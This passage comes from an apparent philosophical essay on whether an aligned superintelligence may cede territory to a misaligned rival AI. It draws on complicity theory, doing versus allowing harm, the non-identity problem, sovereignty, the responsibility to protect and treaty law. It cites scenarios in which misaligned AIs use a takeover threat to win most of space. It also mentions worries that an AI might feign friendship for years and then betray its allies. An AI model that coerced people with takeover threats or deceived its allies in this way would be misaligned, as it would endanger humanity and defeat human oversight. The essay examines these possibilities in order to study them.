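The absolutist's stubbornness may also be useful in negotiation. An indifferent rival might lose very little by treating a million people decently, so it might promise to do so if it knew the ceding side would never sign otherwise. It would have less reason to offer anything if it knew the ceding side would sign whenever the benefits outweighed the harms. But a refusal to bargain can also fail. Margalit recalls that the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat told the Israeli parliament in 1977 that his country's soil was holy and not open to bargaining. Sadat's gamble succeeded, but Margalit warns that such language is very hard to take back and can lead to deadlock and war.

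Now suppose that a rival left in peace will also create a trillion suffering minds, and that each of their lives is as bad as a death. If war would destroy the rival as well as humanity, a consequentialist would now refuse to sign, because signing would create about 1,250 suffering minds for each expected death it prevents. Doubts about whether the minds would be sentient may not change this. Even with a 1 in 1,000 chance that they can suffer, the expected number of sufferers is a billion, still more than the 800 million expected deaths. It is uncomfortable that the fate of everyone on Earth could depend on such a guess, which is a common complaint about consequentialism.

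The result also depends on who survives the war, because a rival that wins gets all of the disputed territory instead of a share. Suppose the number of suffering minds is proportional to the territory the rival holds, and the settlement would leave it with 1 trillion of them. If its share under the settlement is a quarter, victory would mean 4 trillion such minds, and a 10 percent chance of that is an expected 400 billion, so refusing is still better. If its share is a twentieth, victory would mean 20 trillion, or an expected 2 trillion, so signing is better. In general, signing leads to less suffering of this kind only if the rival's share is smaller than its chance of winning. The deal in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario does badly by this standard. The two misaligned AIs estimated their chance of a takeover at 10 percent and received 75 percent of space, so if suffering were proportional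 to territory, their deal would produce seven and a half times as much expected suffering as a war.

The threshold view probably no longer permits signing in the same cases, since there is no reason to override a prohibition to bring about something worse. It could still permit signing if the ceding side bears little responsibility for minds the rival creates later. Margalit's exception may not change at all, because his account of morality covers only human beings. If it also covered the trillion minds, signing could no longer count as preventing worse cruelty unless the rival's share was small.

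The absolutist refuses the agreement in both versions. Absolutism is the only one of these views that can be applied without estimating how many minds the rival will create or whether they can suffer, which is an advantage when nobody can make that estimate. But it also means accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction to spare a million people, and most of us would probably find that risk too high.

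A protective clause could change the consequentialist's answer again. Suppose the clause prevents either all the suffering of the trillion minds or none of it. If war would destroy both sides, signing is better only when the clause has at least a 99.92 percent chance of working. If the rival would survive a war and take everything, and the settlement gives it a quarter, about a 60 percent chance is enough.

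## How responsible is the ceding side for what the rival then does?

If the rival mistreats beings in its territory after the settlement, the ceding side can say that the rival did it. The strength of that excuse depends on what the ceding side itself did, and one settlement can combine three different acts. The ceding side may hand over beings it now protects, as the Western Allies did with Soviet prisoners after Yalta. It may recognise control that the rival already has. Or it may give the rival resources, such as stars or computing hardware, with which the rival later creates new minds. The AI Futures Project's two settlements consist almost entirely of gifts of resources. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out how to judge these kinds of acts, but only for people and states.

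### Doing harm, enabling it and allowing it

Most people think that drowning someone is worse than failing to rescue them. Philippa Foot explained the difference by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to a harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. An agent can initiate the sequence, sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, enable it by removing a barrier, or fail to prevent it. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and failing to prevent as allowing it.

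Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish enabling harm from both doing and allowing it. They think an agent must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland argue from experiments that people in general make the same three-way distinction.

For the ceding side, the main downside of refusing is a higher risk of war. On the threshold view, how bad that war would have to be to justify signing depends on whether signing counts as inflicting harm or as failing to prevent it. Avoiding a 10 percent chance of extinction might justify failing to prevent the misery of a million people, even if it could not justify inflicting that misery.

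Warren Quinn argues that doing harm takes more to justify than failing to help, because the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be helped. But he thinks an unjustified failure to help can be just as bad as an unjustified attack. Similarly, the police may enter a home in circumstances where a neighbour may not, yet an unjustified police raid is no better than an unjustified burglary. If the ceding side only allowed the harm, it still needs a justification, though a weaker one than if it had done the harm itself.

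Consequentialists give the distinction between doing and allowing harm no weight in itself. Jonathan Bennett tried to define it precisely and concluded that an agent does harm, roughly, when most of the ways it could have behaved would not have led to the harm. It is hard to see why the proportion of harmless alternatives should matter morally.

A machine may also lack the permission people have to allow some harms. Fiona Woollard defends that permission by arguing that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if other people's needs could always claim them. Frances Kamm points out that justifications based on an agent's personal point of view may not apply to machines without subjective experience. An aligned superintelligence may have no life of its own for a duty of rescue to take over, but the people it acts for do, and it might have to respect their refusal to risk a war for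 strangers.

### What makes a contribution worse?

Lepora and Goodin give the most detailed account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In a short 2017 summary of the book, published under the same title, they define complicity as a secondary causal contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement makes no causal difference, such as those who pardon a crime that is already over, are not complicit, though they may be doing something else wrong.

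Blame for complicity depends on four factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the framework, combines in a formula:

blame = *R* × *B* × *C* + *R* × *S*

*B* is the badness of the wrong, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is the contributor's responsibility for contributing, which depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew the act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery, but *R* is zero, so the teller is not to blame. *C* is larger if the contribution was essential, close to the harm in the causal chain and hard to reverse. It also matters whether the contributor helped to make the plan or merely complied with it.

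The ceding side wants peace and does not want anyone to suffer, so *S* is zero and only *R* × *B* × *C* remains. The rival's threat of war does not seem to reduce *R* to zero, because the aligned AIs in the published scenarios are not much like the bank teller. Safer-4 is the stronger party and bargains over a few percent of space, and Elara-3 would probably win a war. Ignorance may not be much of an excuse either, since Lepora and Goodin hold contributors responsible for what they could and should have known, and a superintelligence could find out a great deal.

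The formula does not include the rival's own guilt. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. A rival that cannot respond to moral reasons might be incapable of wrongdoing. If so, the ceding side could not be its accomplice, but it would resemble someone who opens a dam above a village, whom we would hold fully responsible for the flood.

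The ceding side may be a co-principal in what the rival does, depending on what the two sides agree to. Lepora and Goodin divide a compromise into reaching an agreement and carrying it out, and they call reaching it a joint action. If the parties agree that the rival may experiment on the inhabitants, the ceding side is arguably a co-principal in the experiments. If they agree only on where the border runs, the ceding side is a co-principal in drawing the border and a contributor to what happens behind it.

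The discussion of blame so far leaves out the good that a contribution does. An aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. Lepora and Goodin accept that this can be the lesser evil but would still call it an evil, whereas Biggar would probably say the agency had done nothing wrong.

### Handing over people one protects

Withdrawing protection is hard to classify as either doing harm or allowing it. In Jeff McMahan's example, someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper. Yet a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems only to let that patient die.

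McMahan holds that withdrawing a barrier counts as allowing harm if the agent provided the barrier and it either still needs the agent's effort or is not yet working. By this test, a ceding side that withdraws its own patrols allows the harm that follows, whereas one that dismantles an automatic defence system built by the inhabitants does harm. Matthew Hanser adds that preventing a rescue is worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. The ceding side's aligned superintelligence acts for the people in the territory as well as for everyone else, so its protection belongs partly to them, and withdrawing it is worse than an outsider's refusal to help.

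Legal reasoning on this question is simpler and leads to a stricter result. In 1986, police in England arrested Jens Soering, a young German who admitted killing his girlfriend's parents in Virginia. Virginia wanted to try him for capital murder, and he argued that conditions on death row would amount to inhuman treatment. The British government replied that handing him over did not "subject" him to anything that Virginia then did.

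The European Court of Human Rights (1989) disagreed, holding that a state is liable for exposing someone to torture or inhuman treatment if it extradites them despite substantial grounds for believing they face a real risk of it. It made no difference that Britain, the extraditing state, had no power over the Virginia authorities. According to the United Nations commentary on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the sender breaches its own obligation, separately from any responsibility for another state's wrong. So a government that hands someone over cannot defend itself by arguing that it contributed little to the torture. It probably cannot plead necessity either, since the ban on torture has no exception for war or national emergency. In this respect the law is close to Margalit's prohibition.

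The European Court of Human Rights found Britain liable for exposing someone to ill-treatment by sending them across a border. The court did not consider ceded territory, where the border moves and the people stay in place. But ceding territory can also expose people to ill-treatment, potentially a million at once.

Britain did have a limited assurance from the Virginia prosecutor. He promised that the judge would be told Britain did not want a death sentence, but he intended to ask for one himself. After the ruling, according to the human rights website EachOther, Virginia agreed not to seek the death penalty, and Britain extradited Soering, who received two life sentences. Refusing to hand him over on bad terms led to better terms, and the same might happen with a rival that had little to lose by agreeing.

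In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a handover is a large contribution to any harm the rival then does to the people in the territory. It is essential to that harm if the rival could not otherwise have reached them, and only the rival's own choices come between the handover and the harm. The handover may also be impossible to reverse once both sides have settled behind the border.

### Recognising control the rival already has

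If the rival already controls a territory, recognising its control removes no barrier and endangers nobody who was safe before. The ceding side is at most failing to prevent what the rival does. If the recognition has no effect, it is not even complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense. But it could easily have an effect. Lepora and Goodin call tacit assent to a wrong "connivance", which becomes complicity if, for example, criminals commit another crime because they know a witness will not report them. A promise never to intervene could similarly embolden a rival that had held back for fear of war.

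International law gives recognition more weight than this. Article 41 of the International Law Commission's articles forbids states to recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of the most basic international norms, or to help maintain it. The commentary in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter* gives the example of Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990, which no state recognised as legal. The rule has an exception for the benefit of the inhabitants. While South Africa ruled Namibia illegally, other states could accept its registrations of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would have hurt only the Namibians.

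A ceding side could similarly deal with the rival over food or medicine without accepting its rule as legitimate. The rival might not object. Human rulers want legitimacy because it makes people more likely to obey them, but a machine that controls every drone in the country may have little need for it.

A party may have a duty to prevent a wrong even if it isn't complicit in it. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica, killing the Muslim men of the town. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that Serbia, which in 1995 was part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, was not complicit. Complicity in genocide requires actively assisting with full knowledge of the facts, and nobody had shown conclusively that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men. But the Court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. A state can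 break that duty by doing nothing if it should have been aware of a serious risk.

A state must try, using all means reasonably available, and its duty grows with its capacity to influence the people responsible. That capacity depends on distance and on political and other links, and the government in Belgrade had closer links to the Bosnian Serbs than any other government. A state can't defend itself by showing that its effort would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. The American general Wesley Clark testified that Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, told him that he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander not to do it and that the commander had not listened. Milošević denied saying this, but the Court took the warning as a sign that he knew of the danger.

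By this standard, a superintelligence nearly as powerful as its rival has a heavy duty to protect people under the rival's control, at least while the two are neighbours. The duty would shrink as the rival's colonies moved out of reach. The Court held that states need only act within the limits of international law, so a ceding side might seem to reduce its duty by promising not to interfere. However, it would arguably be responsible for making that promise.

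The ruling is narrow in other ways. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and a rival that covered farmland with factories might not have that intent. The Court also declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent other wrongs.

### Giving resources for new minds

The ceding side supplies something the rival needs. Ceding empty space harms nobody at the time, and it doesn't remove a barrier that was protecting anyone, because no minds exist there yet to be threatened. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of someone who makes an essential contribution to a murder by smuggling a rifle past security for the assassin. But stars also have harmless uses, so ceding them is more like financing a government that might spend the money on torture.

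Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an internationally wrongful act that would also have been wrongful for the helper. The aid must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential. According to the commentary, the helper does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse its aid, and it must have intended to facilitate the wrong. On that reading, a ceding side that only wanted peace would almost never be responsible.

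*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which it is enough that the helper knew or should have known the circumstances. Lepora and Goodin also think contributing knowingly is enough for moral complicity. This seems right, because if intent were necessary, a ceding side could sell the rival hardware it knew would run minds in agony without being complicit, provided it cared only about the price. The same question arises if a settlement gives the rival launch sites or routes through human territory. Chatham House (2016) discusses a parallel case, in which states let foreign forces cross their airspace or territory to invade Iraq in 2003.

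We can measure the ceding side's contribution by comparing what the rival receives with what it would otherwise have had. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the deal gives the rival seven and a half times as much territory, in expectation, as a war would. If the number of minds under the rival is proportional to its territory, about 87 percent of them would not have existed without the deal.

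The commentary on Article 16 similarly limits what a helper must compensate for if the wrong would clearly have happened anyway. But this excuse works only for helpers. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death still does the torturing, even though a colleague would have done it if the officer had stayed at home.

We can use invented numbers to rank the three acts with the formula. Suppose *R* is 0.5 throughout and *B* is the expected number of miserable lives. Handing over a million people, with *C* at 0.9, scores 450,000. Recognising the rival's rule over 100 million people, with *C* at 0.01, scores 500,000. Giving it empty space with the resources for a trillion minds, with *C* at 0.5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they can suffer, scores 250 million. Blame probably does not rise in proportion to numbers, so these scores are not literal measures of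 it. Still, giving away empty space could be by far the worst of the three acts, even though it looks the most innocent.

### Whose consent would make a difference?

Quinn holds that the right against harm includes an exception for people who wish to be harmed, because the right is meant to give us authority over our own lives. If adults in the territory understand what the rival is likely to do, have a real chance to leave, and decide to stay, the ceding side does not wrong them by withdrawing. Some people would probably stay for their homes or families, or because they expected to do well.

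Each person would have to agree individually. If 70 percent of a province voted to join the rival, the other 30 percent would still not have consented, and would need a right to leave. Even those who agreed to live under a ruler would not have agreed to whatever the ruler does later. International law also limits what a state can waive. According to the commentary on Article 41, a state that has suffered a serious breach cannot settle the matter by waiving its complaint, because the breach concerns the international community as a whole.

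A digital mind that understood the choice could consent as a human adult can, but one copy's consent would not obviously bind another copy that had since had different experiences. The rival could also build minds that agree to anything, like the creatures in *AI 2027* that approve of everything. Their agreement would be evidence of little beyond how the rival had designed them.

Children cannot consent, so parents who stay decide for them. We usually accept such decisions if they serve the child's interests and the child can choose differently later, which here would mean keeping the border open for about eighteen years. Animals will never be able to choose. A human guardian could judge that they would be better off under the rival, which might be true of farmed animals, but that judgement would not be consent.

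### Minds that would not otherwise exist

Nobody can consult minds that do not exist yet, and many of them would owe their existence to the settlement. This raises the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Derek Parfit's example of a community that uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, and much worse afterwards. But the policy also changes who has children with whom, and when, so the people who live later would not have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. Parfit thought there must be some moral reason against the policy, but that reason is hard to identify if, in his phrase, "what is bad must be bad for someone."

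The ceding side could argue in the same way. If it had refused to sign or insisted on a different border, the rival would have created different minds or none, so none of the minds it did create can complain that the settlement made them worse off. The same would eventually be true of humans born in the territory.

The problem might sometimes not apply to digital minds. If a rival would start the same program from the same data under either of two treaties, then arguably the same mind would exist under both, and it would be worse off under the treaty that protected it less.

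Suppose, though, that the minds are different and their lives are barely worth living. Some philosophers accept that creating them wrongs nobody. Others think that an act can harm or wrong a person without making that person worse off. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing does not need a victim to call an act wrong, but would count the creation of these minds in the settlement's favour. If each of a trillion workers had a life one-hundredth as good as a good human life, together they would count for as much as 10 billion good human lives. Parfit called a similar implication of this theory repugnant.

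The ceding side's argument assumes that the lives are worth having, so it fails if they are worse than nothing. A worker that feels almost nothing but fear and distress gains nothing from existing that could make up for its suffering. Its existence is bad for it, so even someone who accepts Parfit's phrase can object on its behalf. We can judge that a life contains far more bad than good without comparing it with never existing, a comparison some philosophers doubt we can make.

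A rival's territory might well contain both good lives and terrible ones. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of its minds live well and the other is in constant agony. The minds in agony get no benefit from the happiness of the rest, even if the good lives outweigh the bad ones, as a utilitarian may think. The non-identity argument does not apply to the minds in agony, so in a population of a trillion, a billion would have a complaint against whoever gave the rival the means to create them.

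## Does sovereignty protect the rival from interference?

Suppose that after the territory is ceded, the ceding side learns that the rival is working people there to death. The rival could answer, as many governments have, that what happens in its territory is nobody else's business. In international law, that answer relies on sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over the people and resources within its borders, which other states have a duty to respect. A superintelligence is not a state, so it has no sovereignty in law, but a settlement might promise it much the same thing. How much weight that promise should carry depends on what sovereignty is meant to protect.

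*The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the report of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, argues that sovereignty makes relations between states more orderly and predictable, is often weak states' best defence against strong ones, and lets peoples shape their own future and keep their own religion and culture. The commission, which Canada set up after the Rwandan genocide and the Kosovo war, compared non-intervention to the doctor's rule of first doing no harm, partly because rebels who expect foreign help have a reason to start a violent campaign. But in consultations around the world, it never heard anyone claim that sovereignty lets a state do whatever it wants to its own people.

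Order matters at least as much between superintelligences as between states, because their wars could kill everyone. The rival is not weak, so it doesn't need sovereignty to protect it. The remaining reason to respect sovereignty concerns the people inside the border, and the best-known philosophical arguments for non-intervention start with them.

### Letting peoples govern themselves

John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that a free country should not usually help another people overthrow its own rulers, even when the rebels are in the right, because such help seldom does lasting good. He thought that people learn to value free institutions by fighting for them, and that if they do not want freedom enough to win it from their own rulers, some general or conspirator will soon take away whatever freedom foreigners give them.

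Mill made an exception to non-intervention for peoples under foreign rule, and he counted any government that survives on foreign support as foreign. A people can be devoted to freedom and still lose to a much stronger army from abroad, so its defeat shows nothing about its fitness to govern itself. Mill thought Britain would have been right to stop Russia from helping Austria crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849, at least if France had joined in.

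Mill, who had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, also limited the rule against intervention to "civilized" nations. In his view, the peoples he called barbarians had no rights as nations, except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become nations. A superintelligence could make the same argument about all of humanity, and could point to a much larger gap in ability. This is a good reason to distrust the argument in both cases.

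Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, defends non-intervention on different grounds, in reply to four critics of his book *Just and Unjust Wars*. He argues that the members of a political community have a right to live under institutions that they and their ancestors have worked out among themselves, and that the government is only their instrument. Foreigners know too little about a community's history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits it, so they must presume a "fit" between the two. A tyranny can therefore be illegitimate at home and still have a right against invasion, because its people have the right to decide whether and when to rebel.

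Nicaragua is one of Walzer's examples. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they had to bargain with other opponents of the regime and commit themselves to a certain kind of government. Walzer argues that a foreign army that rescued them in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short and chosen the new government together with whichever faction it preferred.

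Walzer also imagines an Algeria under a brutal religious dictatorship with deep local roots. Sweden has a chemical that, added to Algeria's water, would turn the whole population into Swedish-style social democrats. Nobody would die or miss the old culture, and basic rights would be much safer. He is still certain that Sweden should not use it, because the Algerians' religion and politics have a value for them that a foreigner's preferences cannot override.

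In some cases, he gives up the presumption that a government fits its community. Other states may help a nation in active revolt against an empire, and they may counter another power's intervention in a civil war. They may also intervene when a government massacres or enslaves its people or expels very large numbers of them, because then either the government doesn't fit the community or no community is left.

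David Luban, one of the four critics, thinks Walzer's rule protects too many governments. His *Just War and Human Rights* (1980) separates the nation, meaning the people, from the state that governs it. Luban argues that a state gets its rights from the consent of those it rules, and he denies that people consent by failing to rebel. A state that rules without consent therefore has no right of its own against intervention. The people keep their right to a legitimate state, so foreigners may intervene but may not annex the country. Luban would allow a war in defence of basic human rights, such as security and subsistence, if the war would violate those rights less severely than peace would. After Walzer replied, Luban's *The Romance of the Nation State* again defended breaching sovereignty to secure these rights.

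Walzer objects that Luban's view would let foreign officials enforce rights that people in another country may not know they have. Walzer too would allow intervention against a government that murdered or starved its people, so the dispute is mostly about ordinary oppression. Luban seems right that a state's rights must come from the people it governs, and Walzer hardly denies it. They disagree mainly about how much foreigners should infer from a government's staying in power, and that inference is very different for a superintelligence than for a human dictator.

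### Would a superintelligence qualify?

Humans captured in ceded territory would belong to a community that existed before the rival arrived and that the rival had no part in making. This is Mill's case of foreign rule, and Walzer would have no reason to presume a fit between the community and its ruler. A rival might rule through a human government, as DeepCent-2 could have done in *AI 2027*, but Mill's point about foreign support would cover that case too.

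Mill and Walzer also assume that rulers can lose. Mill's test is whether a people will fight hard enough to free itself, but that test is uninformative if the ruler can read every message and direct every drone. Walzer argues that no regime survives on force alone, because soldiers and police come from families and villages and will not fight for long without some popular support. The survival of a human dictatorship is therefore some evidence that its people accept it. A machine could rule with drones without that support, so its survival in power would be evidence only of its strength.

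Walzer's view could still protect some communities in ceded territory, though it would protect them from the ceding side too. If the rival took only the deserts and let the towns run themselves, the ceding side would have no right to reform the towns' politics. An aligned superintelligence might be persuasive enough to do through conversation what the Swedish chemical does, and Walzer's objection would also apply to that.

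Minds that the rival makes are a harder case, because the rival could build them to approve of its rule, making the fit between government and people perfect. The chemical in Walzer's example would destroy a culture that Algerians already have, but these minds would have no earlier culture to lose. However, Walzer values fit because a people has developed its institutions through its own long struggles, and here the rival would have designed the people to suit the institutions.

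The approval of minds inside the territory might deserve more respect once they have a history of their own. Minds that ran much faster than human brains could have a long one before outsiders noticed them, with customs and loyalties the rival never planned. But if the rival forced them to work and never let them leave, they would be slaves in the ordinary sense. Walzer says slaves take no part in any process of self-determination, so the rival could not appeal to their self-determination as a reason against interference.

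Some ceded territory might contain nobody except the rival and its copies. Luban argues that a state loses its protection from interference when it rules others without their consent, but here there are no others. Any claim to be left alone there would have to belong to the rival itself.

### The rival's own claim to be left alone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a case for such claims in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is a standard example of a misaligned superintelligence, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Carlsmith separates the fear that Clippy will kill people and take what belongs to them from the fear that it will fill the universe with something worthless. Human ethics has firm rules against killing and stealing, but is much less clear about how to treat someone who merely uses resources badly.

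Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who want to spend nearly all their money on paperclips. A liberal society would let them, just as it lets people collect stamps or watch bad television. Carlsmith calls a wish to stop them a meddling preference, because it concerns what others do in a space that is properly theirs. He thinks decent agents give some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and he is open to extending this to agents that are not sentient. A human who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers with no suffering in it should probably leave most of it alone.

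Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers prosper by honest means and acquire nearly all the galaxies, while everyone else keeps an ample share. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle uninhabited land, which does not justify violence the way an invasion does. In a settlement that gave the rival three quarters of space, the ceding side might lose most of the future's potential value and still have no good grounds for interfering in the rival's territory.

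The case for leaving a rival alone changes once its territory contains someone else. Parents may not torture their children in their own living room, and Carlsmith expects the same rule to apply to digital minds on a home computer. In his example of paperclip lovers, he stipulates that their piles of paperclips contain no suffering or slavery. Liberals need not tolerate sadists who use their own land as a torture chamber, or people who demand to own suffering slaves. He points out that we often justify crossing a boundary by the need to stop another violation inside it. By this reasoning, a rival that makes a mind has no more right to torment it than parents have to torment their child.

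In a reply to Carlsmith on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called tailcalled points out that parents cross a child's boundaries when they abuse the child, but also when they send the child to school or have the child vaccinated. We mostly tell these apart by the harm they do. This matters for minds that the rival creates. A mind built to be in pain had no earlier boundary for the rival to cross, so the objection to building it has to be about harm.

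Tailcalled also worries that someone could mass-produce the simplest entity whose boundaries others must respect. A rival could defend itself this way by filling its territory with protected beings that any intervention would endanger.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children. Tailcalled also proposes that humans could keep the peace by continuing to care about the abuse of human children while leaving the aliens' children to the aliens. This would give the aliens unconditional sovereignty, but it would require humans to stop caring about the aliens' victims, who have the most to lose from the arrangement.

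Another commenter, Wei Dai, objects to handing over large parts of the universe at all. Dai argues that our descendants might decide, after long reflection, that doing so was a moral catastrophe, and that if we wait, we can always share later. Carlsmith replies that a small group of programmers could use the same argument to keep everything from the rest of humanity. Dai answers that sharing with other humans mostly avoids taking power from people who have it, while Carlsmith's proposal would give AIs more than they have. That answer is weaker in a settlement, because the rival already has the power to start a war. But Dai's point about keeping options open still counts against making a border permanent if a temporary one would also keep the peace.

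Others doubt that an AI would be tolerant in return. Seth Herd notes that an AI might respect others' boundaries only until it was strong enough to ignore them. Steven Byrnes adds that few humans can act like sincere friends for years and then betray their allies, but an AI might. Mill held that non-intervention binds governments only if they all accept it, and a rival that broke its promises could hardly appeal to a rule it did not follow.

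### The responsibility to protect

Even if sovereignty gives a state no right to be cruel, other states need to know how severe the cruelty must be before they may use force. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty proposed replacing the debate about a right to intervene with talk of a responsibility to protect. Under this proposal, each state must protect its own population. If it is unwilling or unable to, the responsibility passes to other states, which should try prevention and milder pressure before force.

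The commission would allow force only in response to actual or imminent large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing. It set no number for "large-scale". It did not require genocidal intent, and it included deaths from neglect and from environmental disasters that a state would not deal with, so its criteria would cover a rival whose factories starved people as a side effect.

But the commission excluded human rights violations that fall short of killing or ethnic cleansing. It recommended considering sanctions against a government that systematically imprisons its opponents, but not an invasion. This rule would not permit force against a rival that kept people like well-fed pets, or, apparently, against one that tortured millions of digital minds without letting any die.

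At the 2005 World Summit, UN members adopted a version of the principle with a different list: genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 138 of the *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2005), they accepted that each state must protect its populations from these crimes. In paragraph 139, they said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government was manifestly failing to protect people from them.

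Crimes against humanity include torture and enslavement when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so the 2005 list covers mass torture even if nobody dies. It does not cover neglect that does not amount to one of the four crimes. Both versions concern human populations, and extending them to animals or digital minds would need a separate argument.

Under paragraph 139, only the Security Council can authorise force. The commission's co-chair, Gareth Evans (2026), recalls in *The Birth of R2P* that this had been its last point of dispute. He and Lee Hamilton, a former US congressman, went into a back room to settle whether a group of states could act if a veto blocked the Council. They did not endorse such action, but they warned that the United Nations would lose credibility if it refused to act and others then succeeded. Evans now prefers a simpler comparison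 with a man who runs a red light because his wife is giving birth in the back seat. The man has broken the law but deserves leniency.

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, China or Russia would probably use its Security Council veto to block an intervention, because the Chinese government trusts Deep-2 and copies of Agent-4 run in Russia. The commission asked permanent members to use the veto only when their vital interests were at stake, but a government that depended on one of these AIs would probably claim a vital interest.

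The Security Council has authorised force for this purpose in a few cases, most famously in Libya. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and five, including China and Russia, abstained. Western aircraft stopped the advance, but the bombing went on for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. Libya later fell back into civil war. Russia and China complained that NATO had turned the protection of civilians into regime change. In October 2011, they vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters.

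The commission had tried to separate these aims by saying that overthrowing a regime is not a legitimate objective in itself, though disabling the regime's capacity to harm its people may be essential. The distinction would be even harder to maintain against a superintelligence. A government's ministers can survive losing power, but the only sure way to disable a single mind that runs everything in its territory might be to destroy it. The rival would therefore have reason to treat even a limited rescue as a threat to its existence.

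Governments have not abandoned the principle. The United Nations' *Key documents on the Responsibility to Protect* includes a 2025 report from the Secretary-General marking the principle's twentieth anniversary and a 2026 Human Rights Council resolution on preventing genocide. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called the commitment "more vital than ever" in a statement that an aide read to the General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026). Guterres counted more than 120 conflicts in 2025 and said responses to early warnings were often too little and too late. Evans, who has a stake in the matter, still considers the principle the only approach likely to produce global agreement, but he concedes that it has fallen short in the hardest cases.

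The commission also required that an intervention have a reasonable chance of success and not be likely to do more harm than staying out. It accepted that some people "cannot be rescued except at unacceptable cost". It concluded that these requirements would probably rule out military action against any of the Security Council's five permanent members, and against other major powers, even if every other condition were met. The same reasoning would apply to a powerful rival superintelligence.

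The commission recognised that this looks like a double standard. It answered that being unable to help everyone is no reason to help nobody, and that other kinds of pressure can work on powerful states, as they had on Indonesia over East Timor. This would be little comfort to the people left behind. But the rule protects a major power only because fighting it is too dangerous, and that can change. If the ceding side later found a safe way to help, the requirement of reasonable prospects would no longer rule out intervention, but a promise never to intervene might.

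### Can the ceding side promise never to intervene?

International law limits what states can promise each other. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if, when it is concluded, it conflicts with a peremptory norm, which is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture are standard examples.

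Two states can usually agree to set aside a rule that exists for their own benefit, but they cannot set aside the ban on slavery, because it protects people whose freedom is not theirs to trade. A treaty in which one state permitted another to enslave a province would give the second state no right to do so.

Under Article 44, the parties to a treaty that is void under Article 53 cannot remove the offending clause and keep the rest, so a settlement that permitted slavery would also lose its agreed border. Article 52 also makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force, which could describe a settlement that the rival won by threatening war. The Convention applies only to treaties between states, so applying either rule to a superintelligence is an extension. The moral reasoning behind Article 53 is easy to extend, because the ceding side has no right to permit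 torture and therefore cannot give anyone that permission. Article 52 is harder to extend, because if every promise made under threat were void, the two sides might have no way to avoid a war.

Promising not to intervene is also different from permitting atrocities. States already have a general duty not to use force against each other, and a non-aggression treaty that repeats this duty is valid. If the ceding side promised only not to invade, it would not be authorising anything the rival did afterwards.

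A promise to do nothing, whatever happened, would be harder to defend. The International Court of Justice held in the Srebrenica case that states must use the means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide. Article 41 of the International Law Commission's articles also requires states to cooperate, by lawful means, to end serious breaches of peremptory norms. A promise never to protest, impose sanctions or take in refugees would conflict with both duties. The rival could not rely on such a promise, though lawyers might disagree about whether it would be void from the start or would stop being binding only when an atrocity occurred.

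A rival that understood the law, or merely understood human morality, would expect the ceding side to abandon an absolute promise to stay out once keeping it became intolerable. The rival would therefore offer less in return and might try harder to hide what it was doing. Both sides might do better with a narrower promise, under which the ceding side would stay out unless the rival massacred, enslaved or tortured the beings in its territory, because the rival would then know what it had to avoid.

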